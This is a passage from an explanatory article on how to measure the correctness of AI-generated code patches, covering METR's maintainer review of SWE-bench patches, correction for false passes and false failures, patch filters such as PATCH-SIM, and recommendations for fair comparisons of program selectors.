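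On average, the share of patches that maintainers would merge was 34.9 percentage points lower than the share that passed the tests. But maintainers accepted only 68% of the 47 human-written patches, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. A rate of 34%, for example, became 50%. After this adjustment, the average gap was 24.2 points, and maintainers would still not have merged roughly half of the AI patches that passed.

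METR's adjustment is the correction formula with the maintainer as the grader, α = 0.68 and β = 0. It assumes that maintainers never accept a bad patch and that they reject good AI patches as often as good human ones. The 68% baseline comes from 47 patches and is compatible with a true rate of about 54% to 80%, so an acceptance rate of 34% could correspond to anything from 43% to 63%. METR's confidence intervals don't include this uncertainty.

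The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection:

- **Core functionality:** the patch doesn't fix the issue or has bugs of its own.
- **Breaks other code:** the patch damages another part of the project.
- **Code quality:** the patch is wordy, ignores the project's conventions or has similar faults.

Only the first two describe a program that behaves wrongly. A patch that fixes the issue but has poor style, or changes more code than necessary, is a true pass if the question is whether the program works. The share of rejections is therefore a poor estimate of the share of false passes. The PatchDiff study estimates that 11% of passing patches are wrong, far fewer than the half that were rejected in METR's study, and objections to code quality probably explain part of the difference.

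The mix of reasons also differed between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had more passing patches with faulty core functionality than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mostly in code quality, where GPT-5 did substantially worse than Anthropic's models.

These differences can change a ranking. METR estimated how long a task, measured in human working time, each model can complete half the time. The estimates based on the benchmark's tests were 39 minutes for GPT-5, 35 for Claude Opus 4 and 31 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The order reversed when the estimates were based on the maintainers' decisions, with GPT-5 at 2 minutes, Claude Opus 4 at 4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 6. METR warns that these estimates are unstable. GPT-5's weakness in code quality may also explain its drop in rank, even if the models didn't differ in false passes.

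METR also checked for false failures by having maintainers review 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues. They found valid patches for only one issue. The OpenAI and Datacurve audits found many unfair tests in SWE-bench tasks, but the results may not conflict, because one in 27 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 19% and METR did not choose the patches at random.

### What a fair comparison should report

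A comparison of selectors should give each method the same candidates and report the computation each one used. It should grade the returned programs with tests that were not used to select programs or tune the methods, and estimate the rates of false passes and false failures for each method on a reviewed sample. Reviewers should record bugs separately from objections to style. Wu and colleagues recommend reporting a program as uncertain when reviewers can't decide whether it is correct. Researchers can then calculate accuracy twice, counting the uncertain programs first as correct and then as wrong.

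Counting the wrong programs a method rejects is not enough to judge it, because it may also reject correct ones. Wu and colleagues describe PATCH-SIM, a filter that compares how a program runs before and after a patch. In its first evaluation, it rejected 62 of 110 wrong patches and kept all 29 correct ones. In a later study of ten repair tools, however, it discarded correct patches too, which reduced the number of cases with a correct top-ranked patch from 176 to 127. A newer filter, PRISM, raised the number to 185.

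Studies should also report results by task difficulty, because the grading suite's errors may vary with it. Suppose half the tasks are easy, with α = 1 and β = 0.1, and half are hard, with α = 0.7 and β = 0.3. One selector improves true accuracy by 12 points on the easy tasks, and another by 12 points on the hard ones. Both gain six points of true accuracy overall, but the first selector's measured score rises by 5.4 points and the second's by only 2.4. Studies should also report how many tasks have only correct or only wrong candidates, since the choice of selector makes no difference on those.

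Comparing two selectors takes much less reviewing than measuring the accuracy of either one. When both return the same program, a grading error affects them equally, so reviewers need to judge only the tasks where the selectors return different programs. Suppose two selectors differ on 60 of 500 tasks. If reviewers who don't know which selector chose which program find the first one right on 35 of these tasks and the second on 20, the first is ahead by 15 tasks, or three percentage points. The reviewers read 120 programs instead of 1,000, and the result doesn't depend on α or β.
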